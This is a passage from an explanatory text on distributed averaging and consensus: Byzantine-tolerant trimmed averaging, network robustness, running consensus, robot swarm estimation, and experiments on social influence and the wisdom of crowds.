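A faulty or hostile agent can do more than refuse to move. It may send any number it likes, change it every round, or send different numbers to different neighbours. Trimmed averaging protects the others by discarding extreme values. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (2022) traces the method to early work on approximate agreement between computers, and compares it with the trimmed means that statisticians use against outliers. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) describes a version in which each agent needs to know only F, the largest number of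 faulty neighbours that any honest agent may have:

1. The agent collects its neighbours' estimates.
2. It discards the F highest and the F lowest.
3. It takes a weighted average of the remaining estimates and its own.

The agent does not need to identify the faulty neighbours. If a faulty neighbour's value survives, the agent has discarded F values that are at least as high. At most F − 1 of those can be faulty, so at least one is honest. By the same argument, at least one of the F lowest values it discarded is honest. Every surviving value therefore lies within the range of honest estimates, and no honest agent can leave the range in which the honest agents started.

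Suppose five agents all hear one another. Four are honest and start at 16, 17, 18 and 19 metres, while the fifth always reports 100. With ordinary averaging, everyone would converge to 100. With F = 1, each honest agent discards the highest and lowest estimates it hears and averages the rest with its own, using equal weights. The honest agents then move to 17.67, 18, 18 and 18 after one round and converge to 18. This is still above the honest average of 17.5, because each agent discards an honest low estimate along with the false high one.

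### The connections that trimming needs

Trimming can also prevent honest agents from agreeing. Suppose 100 honest agents form two groups of 50. Each agent hears everyone in its own group and exactly one agent in the other. One group starts at 10 metres and the other at 20. With F = 1, each agent discards the only message that differs from its own estimate, so no estimate ever changes, even though each agent has 50 neighbours. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* notes that even high degree or connectivity does not guarantee agreement.

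The relevant property is robustness. *Construction of the Sparsest Maximally r-Robust Graphs* (2024) defines a network as r-robust if, for any two non-empty sets of agents with no members in common, at least one set contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside that set. If the network is (2F + 1)-robust, honest agents always reach agreement when each has at most F faulty neighbours, because an agent with 2F + 1 neighbours outside its set discards only 2F values and so keeps at least one from outside. The two groups of 50 are only 1-robust, and the guarantee for F = 1 requires 3-robustness. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* reports that for every F there is a 2F-robust network on which the method fails, so the guarantee does not extend to all 2F-robust networks.

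When every agent hears every other, a network of n agents is n/2-robust, rounded up, so it needs at least 4F + 1 agents to meet the condition. That means five agents if one is faulty and 41 if ten are. The requirement differs if the designer can limit the total number of faulty agents and knows that each sends the same value to all its neighbours. *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) gives the exact condition for that case, using a related two-number measure of robustness.

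*Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022), which concerns teams of robots, reports that verifying the two-number measure for an existing network is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large network. It is usually more practical to build a network from a pattern whose robustness is already known.

Changing links and missing identifiers raise the requirements further. Zhang and Tseng (2024), in *Fault-tolerant Consensus in Anonymous Dynamic Network*, consider anonymous agents that know their number, n, and the maximum number of faults, f. To agree to within a chosen tolerance, they need n > 2f if faulty agents only stop, and n > 5f if faulty agents can send arbitrary messages. Eleven agents can tolerate five faults of the first kind but only two of the second. To tolerate those two, each honest agent must also hear from at least eight of the other ten within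 every time window of some fixed length.

### What trimming does to accuracy

All these guarantees concern agreement on a value within the range of the honest agents' starting estimates. *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* calls any such value safe, but a safe value can be as far from the truth as the worst honest starting estimate. Trimming does not preserve the crowd average, even when no agent is faulty.

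Discarding extreme estimates loses little accuracy if the errors are normally distributed and everyone hears everyone. In a large group like this, discarding the highest and lowest tenth of the estimates raises the variance of the result by about 6 per cent. The loss can be much larger if the errors are lopsided or the extreme estimates are the informative ones. Suppose nine of ten gauges read 19 metres and the tenth correctly reads 17. The crowd average is 18.8 metres, but with F = 1 the other nine discard the correct reading and stay at 19. The other agents can't tell an honest agent with unusual information from a faulty one, so a designer should set F no higher than the likely number of faults.

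When the application needs the average itself, agents can try to identify the faults instead of discarding every extreme value. In *Resilient Average Consensus* (2022), agents detect misbehaving neighbours and compensate for the errors those neighbours have introduced. Detection requires evidence, such as an update that does not match the messages the neighbour received, so it cannot catch an agent that starts with a false estimate and then follows the rule.

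## Averaging while new measurements keep arriving

Most sensors and robots measure more than once. If each one takes a new reading every round, the group's estimate can be more accurate than the average of its first readings. They need a rule for combining new readings with estimates that already mix everyone's old ones, and the right rule depends on whether the true value stays fixed.

### Running consensus

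For a fixed true value, Braca, Marano and Matta (2008), in *Enforcing Consensus while Monitoring the Environment in Wireless Sensor Networks*, study a scheme they call running consensus. In round t, each agent does two things:

1. It takes a new reading and mixes it into its estimate, giving the reading a weight of 1/t and the old estimate a weight of (t − 1)/t.
2. It averages the result with its neighbours' results, using doubly stochastic weights.

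An agent that did only the first step would hold the mean of its own readings. The second step doesn't change the group's mean, so the mean of the agents' estimates always equals the mean of all their readings so far.

Suppose the three reservoir gauges use Metropolis weights. Their first readings of 12, 24 and 18 metres become estimates of 16, 18 and 20 after one round. Their second readings are 21, 15 and 15, and each gauge averages its new reading with its current estimate to get 18.5, 16.5 and 17.5. Averaging with neighbours then gives 17.83, 17.5 and 17.17. The mean of these estimates is 17.5 metres, which is also the mean of all six readings.

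The error keeps falling because old readings have had many rounds to spread evenly through the group. Only the latest few are still unevenly spread, and each of those has a weight of just 1/t. If every reading has an independent error with variance σ², the variance of an outer gauge's estimate after t rounds is

σ²/(3t) + 0.4σ²(1 − (4/9)ᵗ)/t²

The first term is what a central aggregator would achieve with all 3t readings. The second is the cost of averaging locally, and it shrinks much faster than the first. With a typical error of 1 metre per reading, the typical errors of the estimates in centimetres are:

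| Rounds | One gauge alone | Outer gauge, running consensus | Central aggregator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 74.5 | 57.7 |
| 10 | 31.6 | 19.3 | 18.3 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 5.81 | 5.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.16 | 1.827 | 1.826 |

Braca (2013), in *Running Consensus for Decentralized Detection*, proves that this happens on any connected network, even if only a few randomly chosen agents communicate in each round. In one of his examples, there are 15 sensors, and one random pair averages in each round. By his formula, each sensor's variance is 15 times the aggregator's after one round, 3 times after 100 rounds and 1.2 times after 1,000.

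Because each new reading creates some new disagreement, the relative gap shrinks only in proportion to 1/t, whereas ordinary averaging removes disagreement exponentially fast. But the network's second eigenvalue matters less, since it affects the size of the gap but not how fast it shrinks. The operator also doesn't have to decide in advance when to stop measuring. If a sensor fails, the readings it has already shared still count in the other sensors' estimates.

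Connectivity matters more when the group must make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a signal is present. An aggregator's chance of error falls exponentially with the number of readings, but Braca notes that the error may fall at a slower exponential rate under running consensus on a poorly connected network. *Large Deviations Performance of Consensus+Innovations Distributed Detection with Non-Gaussian Observations* (2011) likewise finds that performance depends strongly on how fast the network reaches consensus.

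Unequal influence does less harm when measurements keep arriving than when each agent has only one reading. In the ten-agent star with equal attention, each round of ten readings is as informative as 5.8 equally weighted readings, so the group learns more slowly than it could, but the variance of its estimate still tends to zero.

### When the true value moves

Running consensus responds slowly to change because each new reading has less weight than the last. If the water rises by 1 metre after 1,000 rounds, the group's estimate rises by only 9 cm over the next 100 rounds and takes 1,000 rounds to rise by half a metre.

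A constant weight on new readings solves this but adds noise. With a weight of one tenth, the group's mean moves halfway to the new depth in about seven rounds, but it is never more precise than the plain average of 19 rounds of readings.

A Kalman filter calculates the weight from a model of how the target moves. It keeps an estimate and its variance. In each round it raises the variance to allow for movement since the last reading, then averages the old estimate and the new reading, weighting each by its precision. *Messaging strategies and the emergence of echo chambers in collective decision-making* (Kong, Leonard and Hein, 2026) describes a distributed version by Olfati-Saber, in which each sensor runs a small Kalman filter and consensus filters combine information across the network.

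When the target moves, taking readings for longer cannot make up for having too few sensors. Suppose the depth drifts randomly by about 1 cm per round and each reading has a typical error of 10 cm. With a single gauge and an ideal Kalman filter, the typical error never falls below 3.1 cm. With a hundred gauges that pooled their readings perfectly, it would fall to 0.8 cm.

### Averaging beliefs about a fixed fact

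When agents want to know which of several possibilities is true, such as whether a valve is leaking, each agent holds a probability for every possibility. In the non-Bayesian rule of Jadbabaie and co-authors, an agent first applies Bayes' rule to its own new signal, then averages the result with its neighbours' beliefs. The order of these steps resembles running consensus, but Bayes' rule determines how much the new signal counts.

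Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 0.5 to a valve leaking, and its neighbour assigns 0.8. The agent then observes a signal that is twice as likely if the valve is leaking as if it is not. Bayes' rule raises the agent's belief to 0.67, and averaging this equally with the neighbour's belief gives 0.73. *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Heterogeneous and Time-Varying Aggregation Rules* (Oukaci, Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides, 2026) analyses the opposite order. The agent would average the two beliefs first, giving 0.65, and the signal would raise this to 0.79.

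Oukaci and colleagues prove that all agents eventually become certain of the truth, even if they combine beliefs in different ways and change their methods over time. The network must be strongly connected, and the agents' signals must together distinguish the truth from every alternative, though no single agent's signals have to. They also restrict the starting beliefs and the combining rules. Communication can't make the group learn faster than its signals allow, and under some rules a single uninformed agent can slow everyone down.

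These agents hear the same evidence repeatedly, which causes persuasion bias, but plain averaging does not make them more certain each time they hear it. Two beliefs of 0.8 average to 0.8. An agent that instead treated them as independent evidence, starting from even odds, would conclude 0.94.

### Double counting and overconfidence

The same mistake is more damaging when agents exchange precisions along with their estimates. Suppose two gauges each take a reading with a typical error of 10 cm and exchange the results. Both now hold the average, with a typical error of 7.1 cm. If they exchange estimates again and treat them as independent, the average doesn't change but its stated precision doubles. After ten exchanges, the stated error is 0.3 cm, although there are still only two readings.

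When new readings arrive every round, the mistake also makes the estimate less accurate. If the stated precision more than doubles each round, a new reading soon has almost no weight. The two gauges' first readings keep half the weight forever, their second readings a quarter, and so on.

Covariance intersection prevents this. To combine estimates a and b with precisions pₐ and p_b, an agent chooses a number c between zero and one and calculates

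precision = c pₐ + (1 − c) p_b

estimate = [c pₐ a + (1 − c) p_b b] / precision

Combining two equally precise estimates therefore leaves the stated precision unchanged, so it isn't overstated even if both estimates rest on the same data. Each gauge can still add the full precision of its own new reading, because that reading's error is independent of all earlier errors. After t rounds of exchanging estimates and then adding a reading, each gauge's stated precision equals that of t readings, and its newest reading gets a weight of 1/t, as in running consensus.

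| | Actual error after 10 rounds | Stated error | Actual error after 100 rounds | Stated error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treating estimates as independent | 4.1 cm | 0.3 cm | 4.1 cm | Practically zero |
| Covariance intersection | 2.3 cm | 3.2 cm | 0.7 cm | 1.0 cm |

The stated error is again cautious. For a single number, choosing c to give the highest stated precision amounts to picking the more precise estimate. The method gains more when agents estimate several quantities. Suppose one robot can locate a target to within 1 metre east–west and 10 metres north–south, and another can locate it to within 10 metres east–west and 1 metre north–south. Setting c = ½ then gives a safe error of 1.4 metres in both directions.

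Assuming independence can still work well over a short run. In *Leveraging Uncertainty in Collective Opinion Dynamics with Heterogeneity*, Mengers, Raoufi and colleagues (2024) simulated agents that weighted each other by stated uncertainty, and compared them with agents that used fixed weights. When agents differed in accuracy or in their number of neighbours, those that assumed independence had the lowest errors, because confident agents drew the others into agreement sooner. In uniform groups, the same assumption increased bias. The simulations started from one set of estimates and ran for a fixed time, so overconfident agents had no later readings to ignore. Performance was much worse when the most connected agents greatly overstated their accuracy.

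### Four ways to share information about a changing state

Kong and colleagues studied how much weight agents should give each other when the truth keeps changing. They simulated 512 agents in a random network in which each agent heard from eight others on average. The true state was either +1 or −1 and switched every 250 rounds. In each round, every agent observed the state with noise that had a standard deviation of 2.24 and persisted somewhat from one round to the next. The agent then formed an estimate and guessed the state from the estimate's sign.

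If an agent hears k neighbours, its estimate is

(own observation + ω × sum of their messages) / (1 + kω)

The social weight, ω, is the weight of one neighbour's message relative to the agent's own observation. The messages come from the previous round. The study compared four kinds:

- **Observations.** Agents pass on what they have just observed.
- **Estimates.** Agents pass on their current estimates, as in DeGroot's model.
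- **Rounded estimates.** Agents send only the nearest of a few permitted values, such as +1 or −1. This represents cases where agents see each other's actions but not their reasons.
- **Estimates with limited attention.** Agents send exact estimates, but each receiver uses only the few with the largest absolute values.

Giving neighbours some weight helped in all four cases. An agent that ignores its neighbours is right about 67 per cent of the time at this noise level. If it gives eight neighbours' observations the same weight as its own, it is right about 91 per cent of the time while the state is steady.

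As the social weight rose past its best value, accuracy fell gradually when agents shared observations or exact estimates. With rounded messages or limited attention, accuracy fell sharply, eventually below that of agents that ignored each other.

Kong and colleagues explain the peak by separating two kinds of error. As agents give more weight to each other, they make fewer wrong guesses because of noise (robustness error) but more because they respond late or not at all to a switch (sensitivity error). Accuracy is highest where the two errors combined are smallest.

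With exact estimates, the delay grows slowly with ω. If each agent has eight neighbours, the group's mean estimate crosses zero about 6 rounds after a switch when ω is 1, and about 23 rounds after a switch when ω is 4. The group always recovers, because even a small change in one agent's estimate reaches its neighbours.

Rounding hides these small changes, because an agent whose estimate has moved from −1 to −0.2 still sends −1. If the state has just switched to +1 but all eight of an agent's neighbours are still sending −1, the agent changes its guess only if its own observation exceeds 8ω. A third of such agents would change in the first round at ω = 0.25, 9 per cent at ω = 0.5, and fewer than one in a thousand at ω = 1. At ω = 4, the observation would have to exceed 32, which practically never happens.

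The group is then stuck, with each agent sending the old answer because its neighbours do. The group's sensitivity error reaches 0.5, since an answer that never changes is right only half the time. Just below the critical weight, the group responds, but after long delays.

Limited attention causes lock-in in another way. After a switch, the agents that have begun to change have estimates near zero, while the others' estimates are still far from zero. If an agent receives −1.3, −1.1, −0.2 and 0.4 and uses only the two strongest messages, −1.3 and −1.1, it ignores the agents that are changing.

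Lock-in occurred even when every agent heard every other, unlike the rounding problem that left a line of gauges stuck with different fixed estimates. It also persisted when the switches came at random times and when agents remembered their previous estimates. With memory, the collapse came at an even lower social weight. Likewise, a simulated circuit of neurons locked in when the neurons communicated by all-or-nothing spikes but not when they shared continuous voltages.

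The best social weight depends on the network, the noise and the rate of switching. With two-valued messages, the weight that worked best at a noise level of 0.67 caused lock-in at 2.24. When these conditions are uncertain, a low social weight is safer even if it loses some accuracy, because too high a weight can disable the group.

Finer rounding also reduces the risk of lock-in, and so does including some agents with few neighbours. With ω = 1, an agent with two neighbours needs an observation above 2 to change its guess, so it often responds early and can start a wider change. A network without loops cannot lock in, but its best accuracy is lower because it averages out less noise.

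Occasional feedback can free even a group that is already locked in. In one simulation with ω = 4, each agent had a 1 in 5,000 chance per round of learning whether its latest guess was right. An agent that learned it was wrong stopped listening to others, or started again if it had already stopped. The whole group received only about 26 checks between switches, yet it gradually began to follow the state. The agents that kept listening then sent more informative messages than those that had stopped. Feedback slightly lowered the best accuracy but removed the sudden collapse. It requires an outside source of correct answers, such as whether a forager finds food.

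### Robots that move while they estimate

When a robot moves, both its measurements and the set of robots it can receive messages from can change. Raoufi, Romanczuk and Hamann (2023), in *Estimation of continuous environments by robot swarms*, tested this with up to 40 Kilobots, simple robots about 3 cm across that communicate over roughly 10 cm. The robots had to estimate the mean light level in an area, then gather where the light matched that level.

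The robots started close together near the centre of a cone-shaped pattern of light, so their readings shared a bias that averaging could not remove. They therefore spread out first, each walking randomly but using the strength of its neighbours' infrared signals to stay in contact. The swarm stayed largely connected, whereas a purely random walk cut off almost half the robots within three minutes.

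The robots then averaged for 100 rounds. A robot with N neighbours, an estimate z and a current light reading r updated to

αz + (1 − α)(r + sum of neighbours' estimates) / (1 + N)

where α is the weight on its own previous estimate. Because the robots hardly moved during this phase, r was roughly the same reading each time. A robot with four neighbours therefore behaved like a partly stubborn agent that always gives its own location a fifth of the weight, and the swarm could not agree exactly. In 1,000 simulated runs for each setting, robots with more neighbours ended closer together.

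Spreading out reduces bias but leaves each robot with fewer neighbours, which weakens agreement and can slow it. When the robots later move towards the light level they have estimated, those with similar estimates come together and form new links.

In eight runs with 40 real robots, the error in the swarm's mean position fell to a low level after about 200 seconds of spreading out. The robots then gathered around a ring about 25 cm from the centre, where the light was close to its mean. They gathered more precisely than robots that did not communicate in control runs. The control robots explored for a preset time, and the longer they explored, the more of them got lost. The communicating swarm had more difficulty with a ridge-shaped light pattern and split into two clusters, one on each side.

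The experiment is stronger evidence for the complete procedure than for the averaging step alone. Raoufi and colleagues could not read the robots' internal estimates, so they inferred them from the robots' positions. The control robots also moved differently, and some of the improvement may have come from staying together rather than from averaging.

### Robots with imperfect sensors

Chin, Khaluf and Pinciroli (2023), in *Minimalistic Collective Perception with Imperfect Sensors*, gave simulated robots a simpler quantity to estimate, the share of black tiles on a floor. Each sensor sometimes confuses black with white, but the robot knows how often. If the sensor is right 75 per cent of the time for both colours and reports black on 52.5 per cent of tiles, the robot calculates the true share as

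(0.525 − 0.25) / (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.55

The robot also calculates the precision of this estimate. A sensor that is right 52.5 per cent of the time needs more than 300 times as many tiles as one that is right 95 per cent of the time to reach the same precision.

Each robot then takes a precision-weighted average of its own estimate and its neighbours'. It sends out only the estimate based on its own observations, so no observation counts twice. This limits information to travelling one link, so a robot in a ring uses data only from itself and its two neighbours, while a fully connected robot uses data from every robot. With 100 robots, the median error was still below 0.05 in ring and scale-free networks, but fully connected robots reached accurate estimates much sooner.

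A robot that misjudges its sensor's accuracy produces a biased estimate. If 95 per cent of the tiles are black, a sensor that is right 75 per cent of the time reports black on 72.5 per cent of them. A robot that believes this sensor is 95 per cent accurate will estimate that 75 per cent of the tiles are black. It also overstates the precision of its estimate by a factor of more than three, so its neighbours give the wrong answer too much weight.

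*Adaptive Self-Calibration for Minimalistic Collective Perception by Imperfect Robot Swarms* (2024) lets robots use their neighbours' estimates to correct the accuracy they assume for their own sensors. In the example, if the neighbours estimate that the share of black tiles is 0.95, the robot can work out that its sensor is right only 75 per cent of the time. This would be impossible if exactly half the tiles were black, because the sensor would then report black half the time whatever its accuracy. *BayesCPF* (2025) deals with sensors that degrade, and has robots share estimates while they track their own accuracy.

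In tests with 30 trials per condition, self-calibration improved the swarm's estimates when only some robots had wrong settings. It worked best if only those robots recalibrated. When every robot recalibrated, overconfident robots led correctly calibrated ones to change their settings.

Self-calibration gave no benefit when all the robots were wrong about their sensors' accuracy. If they all believe that their 75 per cent accurate sensors are 95 per cent accurate, they all calculate that the share of black tiles is 0.75. On a floor with that share, a 95 per cent accurate sensor would report black on 72.5 per cent of tiles, so nothing the robots observe contradicts their belief.

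## Groups of people: what the experiments found

People decide for themselves how much weight to give each other's answers, and they may follow some rule other than averaging. So the formulas for influence and precision apply to a human group only if its members roughly follow DeGroot's model. Even then, exchanging answers can improve one measure of accuracy and worsen another.

### Averaging or Bayesian reasoning

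A person who reasons by Bayes' rule infers from their neighbours' answers what those neighbours saw, and so avoids counting the same evidence twice. Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri, in *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, designed a game to distinguish such people from averagers. They ran it with 665 villagers in Karnataka, India, in 2011 and with 350 students at ITAM, a university in Mexico City, in 2017.

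Seven people played at a time, and each had a map of the network. The experimenters randomly picked one of two bags, one with five yellow balls and two blue, the other with five blue and two yellow. Each player received a private signal about the bag's main colour, which was right with probability 5/7, and then guessed the bag. In each later round, players saw their neighbours' earlier guesses and guessed again. A game lasted six rounds on average, and players were paid if their guess in one randomly chosen round was correct.

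With only two possible guesses, an averaging player follows the majority of the latest guesses, including their own. A Bayesian player would sometimes guess differently. Suppose Ben is Ana's neighbour and is also linked to all her other neighbours, as well as to people she isn't linked to. Ben sees everything Ana sees and more, so if everyone reasons by Bayes' rule, Ana should copy Ben's last guess. Villagers in Ana's position failed to do so 83 per cent of the time, and students 55 per cent.

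Another test uses clans, which Chandrasekhar and colleagues define as sets of people who each have at least as many links inside the set as outside. If the members of a clan average, they never change their guess once they agree, because each of them always sees a majority in favour of it. In the experiment, some clans agreed on the wrong bag when Bayesian players would later have changed their minds. Among the villagers, 95 per cent of these clans stayed wrong, compared with 30 per cent among the students.

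Chandrasekhar and colleagues estimate from the full record of guesses that 10 per cent of the villagers and 50 per cent of the students were Bayesian. The standard errors are 13 and 18 percentage points, so the villagers' behaviour is compatible with there being no Bayesians among them. Neither model fits all the guesses. Both predict that a player will follow the majority they can see in the second round, but about 13 per cent of guesses in that round went against it.

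Averaging does more harm with yes-or-no guesses than with numbers. If each person's signal has a 2/7 chance of being wrong, all three members of a small clan start with the wrong signal with probability (2/7)³, or about 2 per cent. If they then follow the majority, they stay wrong however many other people know the answer. Chandrasekhar and colleagues prove that a growing network with many small clans can therefore fail to learn the truth, even though the same people would learn it by exchanging exact beliefs. They also simulated majority-following on the networks of 75 Indian villages, with signals that were right 60 per cent of the time. On average, between a fifth and a quarter of the villagers got stuck on the wrong answer.

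Experiments in which people exchange exact numbers are closer to DeGroot's model. Chandrasekhar and colleagues describe an experiment by Corazzini and co-authors (2012), who asked people in four-person networks to estimate the mean of everyone's starting signals. The final estimates showed double counting, as DeGroot's rule predicts. In an earlier experiment, Choi and co-authors (2005) found behaviour consistent with Bayesian reasoning, but their networks had only three people, which made the inference much simpler.

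### What changes when people see each other's answers

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 students in Zurich six questions about geography and crime, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy. The students sat in separate cubicles in groups of twelve and answered each question five times. For two questions they were told nothing about the others' answers, for two they saw the group's mean after every round, and for two they saw everyone's answers from all earlier rounds. Answers within 40 per cent of the truth earned points, and closer answers earned more, so the students had no reason to agree for its own sake.

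Most answers were low and a few were enormous, so Lorenz and colleagues took logarithms before measuring accuracy. They measured the group's error as the squared difference between the mean of the logarithms and the logarithm of the true value. This amounts to judging the group by its geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n answers. They measured diversity by the variance of the logarithms.

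Seeing other people's answers greatly reduced diversity but did not significantly reduce the group's error. The truth also ended up nearer the edge of the range of answers, and the students became more confident. Lorenz and colleagues concluded that even mild social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowds.

Ordinary averaging would produce much the same pattern. Suppose three people guess 10, 20 and 30 when the true value is 26, and each then moves halfway to the group's mean.

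| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 10, 20, 30 | 15, 20, 25 |
| Squared error of the group's mean | 36 | 36 |
| Variance of the estimates | 66.7 | 16.7 |
| Average squared error of the individuals | 102.7 | 52.7 |

In each column, the last row is the sum of the two above it. This holds for any set of estimates, so if a group's diversity falls while its collective error stays the same, its members must have become more accurate on average. The example also reproduces the shift in where the truth lies relative to the estimates, since the true value, 26, is inside the first range of estimates but outside the second.

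*Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd* (Farrell, 2011) reanalysed the Zurich data and found that individual error had fallen. *Reply to Farrell* (Rauhut, 2011) answered that such an improvement can imply "collective tunnel vision". It also pointed out that the students rated their confidence before they learned how much they had earned, so their growing confidence was not a response to success.

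Both sides have a point, because they have different users in mind. A student who must act on their own answer benefits from seeing the other students' answers. An outsider who could have collected the first answers gains almost nothing from letting the students share them, and loses the wide spread of answers from which they could have seen how little the group knew.

Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, found a clear benefit from social influence, measured by individual error. They gave 16 questions to University of Pennsylvania students in three conditions of 92 to 96 people each. In one, people worked alone and answered twice. In the other two, groups of 8 to 10 saw a table of everyone's first answers and confidence ratings, and chatted online for 90 seconds before answering again.

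People working alone were no more accurate on their second answers than on their first for any question. When people discussed the questions, individual accuracy improved significantly on 12 of the 16, both when the experimenters paid them for their own accuracy and when they paid them for the accuracy of the group's median. In the groups paid for the median's accuracy, the typical person's error in estimating the height of the world's tallest structure fell from 2,093 feet to 948. The spread of answers also narrowed on more than 80 per cent of the questions. The experiment does not isolate the effect of averaging, since people could share facts and reasons in the chat as well as numbers.

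### Networks with and without a hub

In the Zurich experiment, everyone received the same information about the group. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) reports an experiment that varied the network. Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola recruited 1,360 people online and placed most of them in networks of 40. In 13 decentralised networks, everyone had the same number of neighbours. In another 13, one randomly chosen person was a hub with many more links than anyone else. Eight control groups of 40 answered the same questions without seeing other people's answers.

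The participants looked at pictures and estimated quantities such as the number of sweets in a jar or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. They answered three times. Between answers, those in networks saw the mean of their neighbours' latest estimates. The experimenters paid them for the accuracy of their final answer. To compare errors across questions, the experimenters divided each error by the standard deviation of the first answers to that question.

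| Change from first to third answer | Error of the group's mean | Error of the group's median |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralised networks | −10% | −12% |
| Hub pulls the group towards the truth | −43% | −48% |
| Hub pulls the group away from the truth | +19% | +32% |
| Control groups | No significant change | No significant change |

In the decentralised networks, average individual error fell by 23 per cent and the standard deviation of the answers by 43 per cent. Diversity dropped sharply, as it had in Zurich, but this time the group's estimate also improved. In the control groups, both measures fell by only 3 per cent.

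Diversity fell by almost the same amount in the networks with a hub, but on average neither their mean nor their median reliably improved. The result depended on the hub's first answer. The gap between that answer and the group's first mean had a correlation of 0.92 with the change in the group's mean. A hub could help even if its answer was less accurate than the group's mean. If the true number of sweets is 100 and the group's mean is 90, a hub that guesses 120 still pulls the mean in the right direction.

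Becker argues that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect an improvement of the size he found, and supports this with simulations based on data from earlier experiments. The two studies also used different averages to judge the group. Lorenz and colleagues used the geometric mean, while Becker used the ordinary mean and the median.

### Accurate people revise less

If everyone in a decentralised network kept the same weight on their own answer, the group's mean would not change. The mean became more accurate because people who started close to the truth changed their answers less. The correlation between a person's initial error and the size of their revision was 0.41.

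This correlation alone does not show that accurate people had more influence. Someone with a very wrong answer is usually far from their neighbours' average, so they change their answer a lot even if they keep the same self-weight as everyone else. Becker therefore compared people at the same distance from their neighbours' average, and found a smaller correlation of 0.25. On questions where this second correlation was stronger, the group's mean tended to improve more.

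The same data allow a direct test of the averaging rule. If someone first answers 100, sees that their neighbours' average is 200 and changes their answer to 130, they have put 70 per cent of the weight on their own estimate. Becker calculated this self-weight for every revision. More than 80 per cent of the results lay between zero and one, as averaging requires. In the remaining cases, people either moved away from their neighbours' average or went past it.

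In Becker's fitted line, someone whose first answer is exactly right has a self-weight of 0.74, and self-weight falls by 0.05 for each unit of error. On the counting questions, one unit means being wrong by a factor of about 2.7. Under repeated averaging on a decentralised network, a person's influence is inversely proportional to the weight they give to others. An accurate person would give others 0.26 and someone wrong by a factor of 2.7 would give them 0.31, so the accurate person would have about 19 per cent more influence. A group can use this modest advantage only if its members have some idea of how much they know.

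Gürçay and colleagues build that idea into a model of how people revise their estimates. They asked each person how many others in the group would do worse on the question. In their model, a person in a group of ten who answers "six" gives 60 per cent of the weight to their own estimate and 40 per cent to the group's median. Someone who expects to do worse than everyone else adopts the median.

### Skewed guesses

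When people guess a positive quantity, they can be too low by at most the quantity itself, but there is no limit to how far they can be too high. A few huge guesses can then dominate the mean. The first answers of all 144 students in Lorenz and colleagues' experiment show how large the effect can be:

| Question | True value | Mean | Geometric mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People per square kilometre in Switzerland | 184 | 2,644 | 132 | 130 |
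| Swiss–Italian border, in km | 734 | 1,959 | 338 | 300 |
| New immigrants to Zurich | 10,067 | 26,773 | 8,178 | 10,000 |
| Murders in Switzerland, 2006 | 198 | 838 | 174 | 170 |
| Rapes in Switzerland, 2006 | 639 | 1,017 | 285 | 250 |
| Assaults in Switzerland, 2006 | 9,272 | 135,051 | 6,039 | 4,000 |

The mean was too high on all six questions. The geometric mean was closer to the truth than the mean on all six, and the median was closer on five. But both alternatives were more than 50 per cent too low on the questions about the border and rapes.

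A smaller example makes it easier to follow what averaging does to such guesses. Nine people guess 40, 50, 60, 80, 100, 120, 160, 190 and 1,000, and the true value is 110. Their mean is 200. If they all hear each other and weight everyone equally, they all adopt 200 after one round, with these effects:

- The error of the group's mean stays at 90.
- The error of the group's median rises from 10 to 90.
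- The average individual error falls from 139 to 90.
- Eight of the nine people end up further from the truth than they started.

A researcher could therefore report that the exchange helped, harmed or made no difference, depending on the measure. The average individual error falls only because the person who guessed 1,000 improves so much.

Other ways of combining the same nine guesses do better or worse than the mean:

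| Method | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 200 | 90 |
| Median | 100 | 10 |
| Geometric mean | 115 | 5 |
| Repeated averaging, where the person who guessed 1,000 keeps no self-weight and the others keep three quarters | 127 | 17 |
| An extra third of the influence for the person who guessed 100 | 167 | 57 |
| An extra third of the influence for the person who guessed 1,000 | 467 | 357 |

In the fourth row, each of the eight moderate guessers has four times the influence of the ninth person, whose share of the result falls from 11 to 3 per cent. So a group can correct much of the skew without a statistician if the people with absurd guesses realise they are guessing.

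Software agents can reach the geometric mean by local averaging. Each agent takes the logarithm of its starting estimate, the agents average the logarithms with doubly stochastic weights, and each converts the result back. This is harder with people. Lorenz and colleagues considered showing their students the geometric mean, but chose the ordinary mean because most people would not have understood the alternative. An organiser who can collect the answers could instead show the median, which is easy to explain.

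The choice should depend on how the guesses are distributed. Suppose their logarithms follow a normal distribution with standard deviation τ, so that the guesses themselves are log-normal. In a large crowd, the mean is then

mean = median × e^(τ²/2)

and it exceeds the median by a factor that grows quickly with the spread:

| Spread, τ | Mean if the median is correct | Mean if the median is 30% too low |
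|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% too high | 21% too low |
| 1 | 65% too high | 15% too high |
| 1.5 | 208% too high | 116% too high |

These errors are biases, so adding more people cannot remove them. If people tend to guess low and the spread is moderate, the large guesses pull the mean up and partly cancel the underestimate, which makes the mean more accurate than the median. With a wide spread, the mean is far too high in both columns. An organiser who has the true answers to similar past questions can check which case applies.

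### When a hub improves the estimate

Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, identifies centralisation as the key network property for the wisdom of the crowd. This fits the Golub–Jackson theorem, in which a crowd whose starting estimates are right on average converges on the truth only if every individual's influence vanishes as the crowd grows. When guesses are skewed, however, their mean is often far from the truth, and unequal influence may then bring the group closer to it.

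Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, the published version of their 2020 paper, develop this argument. In their model, one randomly chosen person receives an extra share ω of the influence and everyone divides the rest equally:

group's estimate = ω × that person's guess + (1 − ω) × mean of all guesses

They then calculate the probability that this estimate is closer to the truth than the plain mean.

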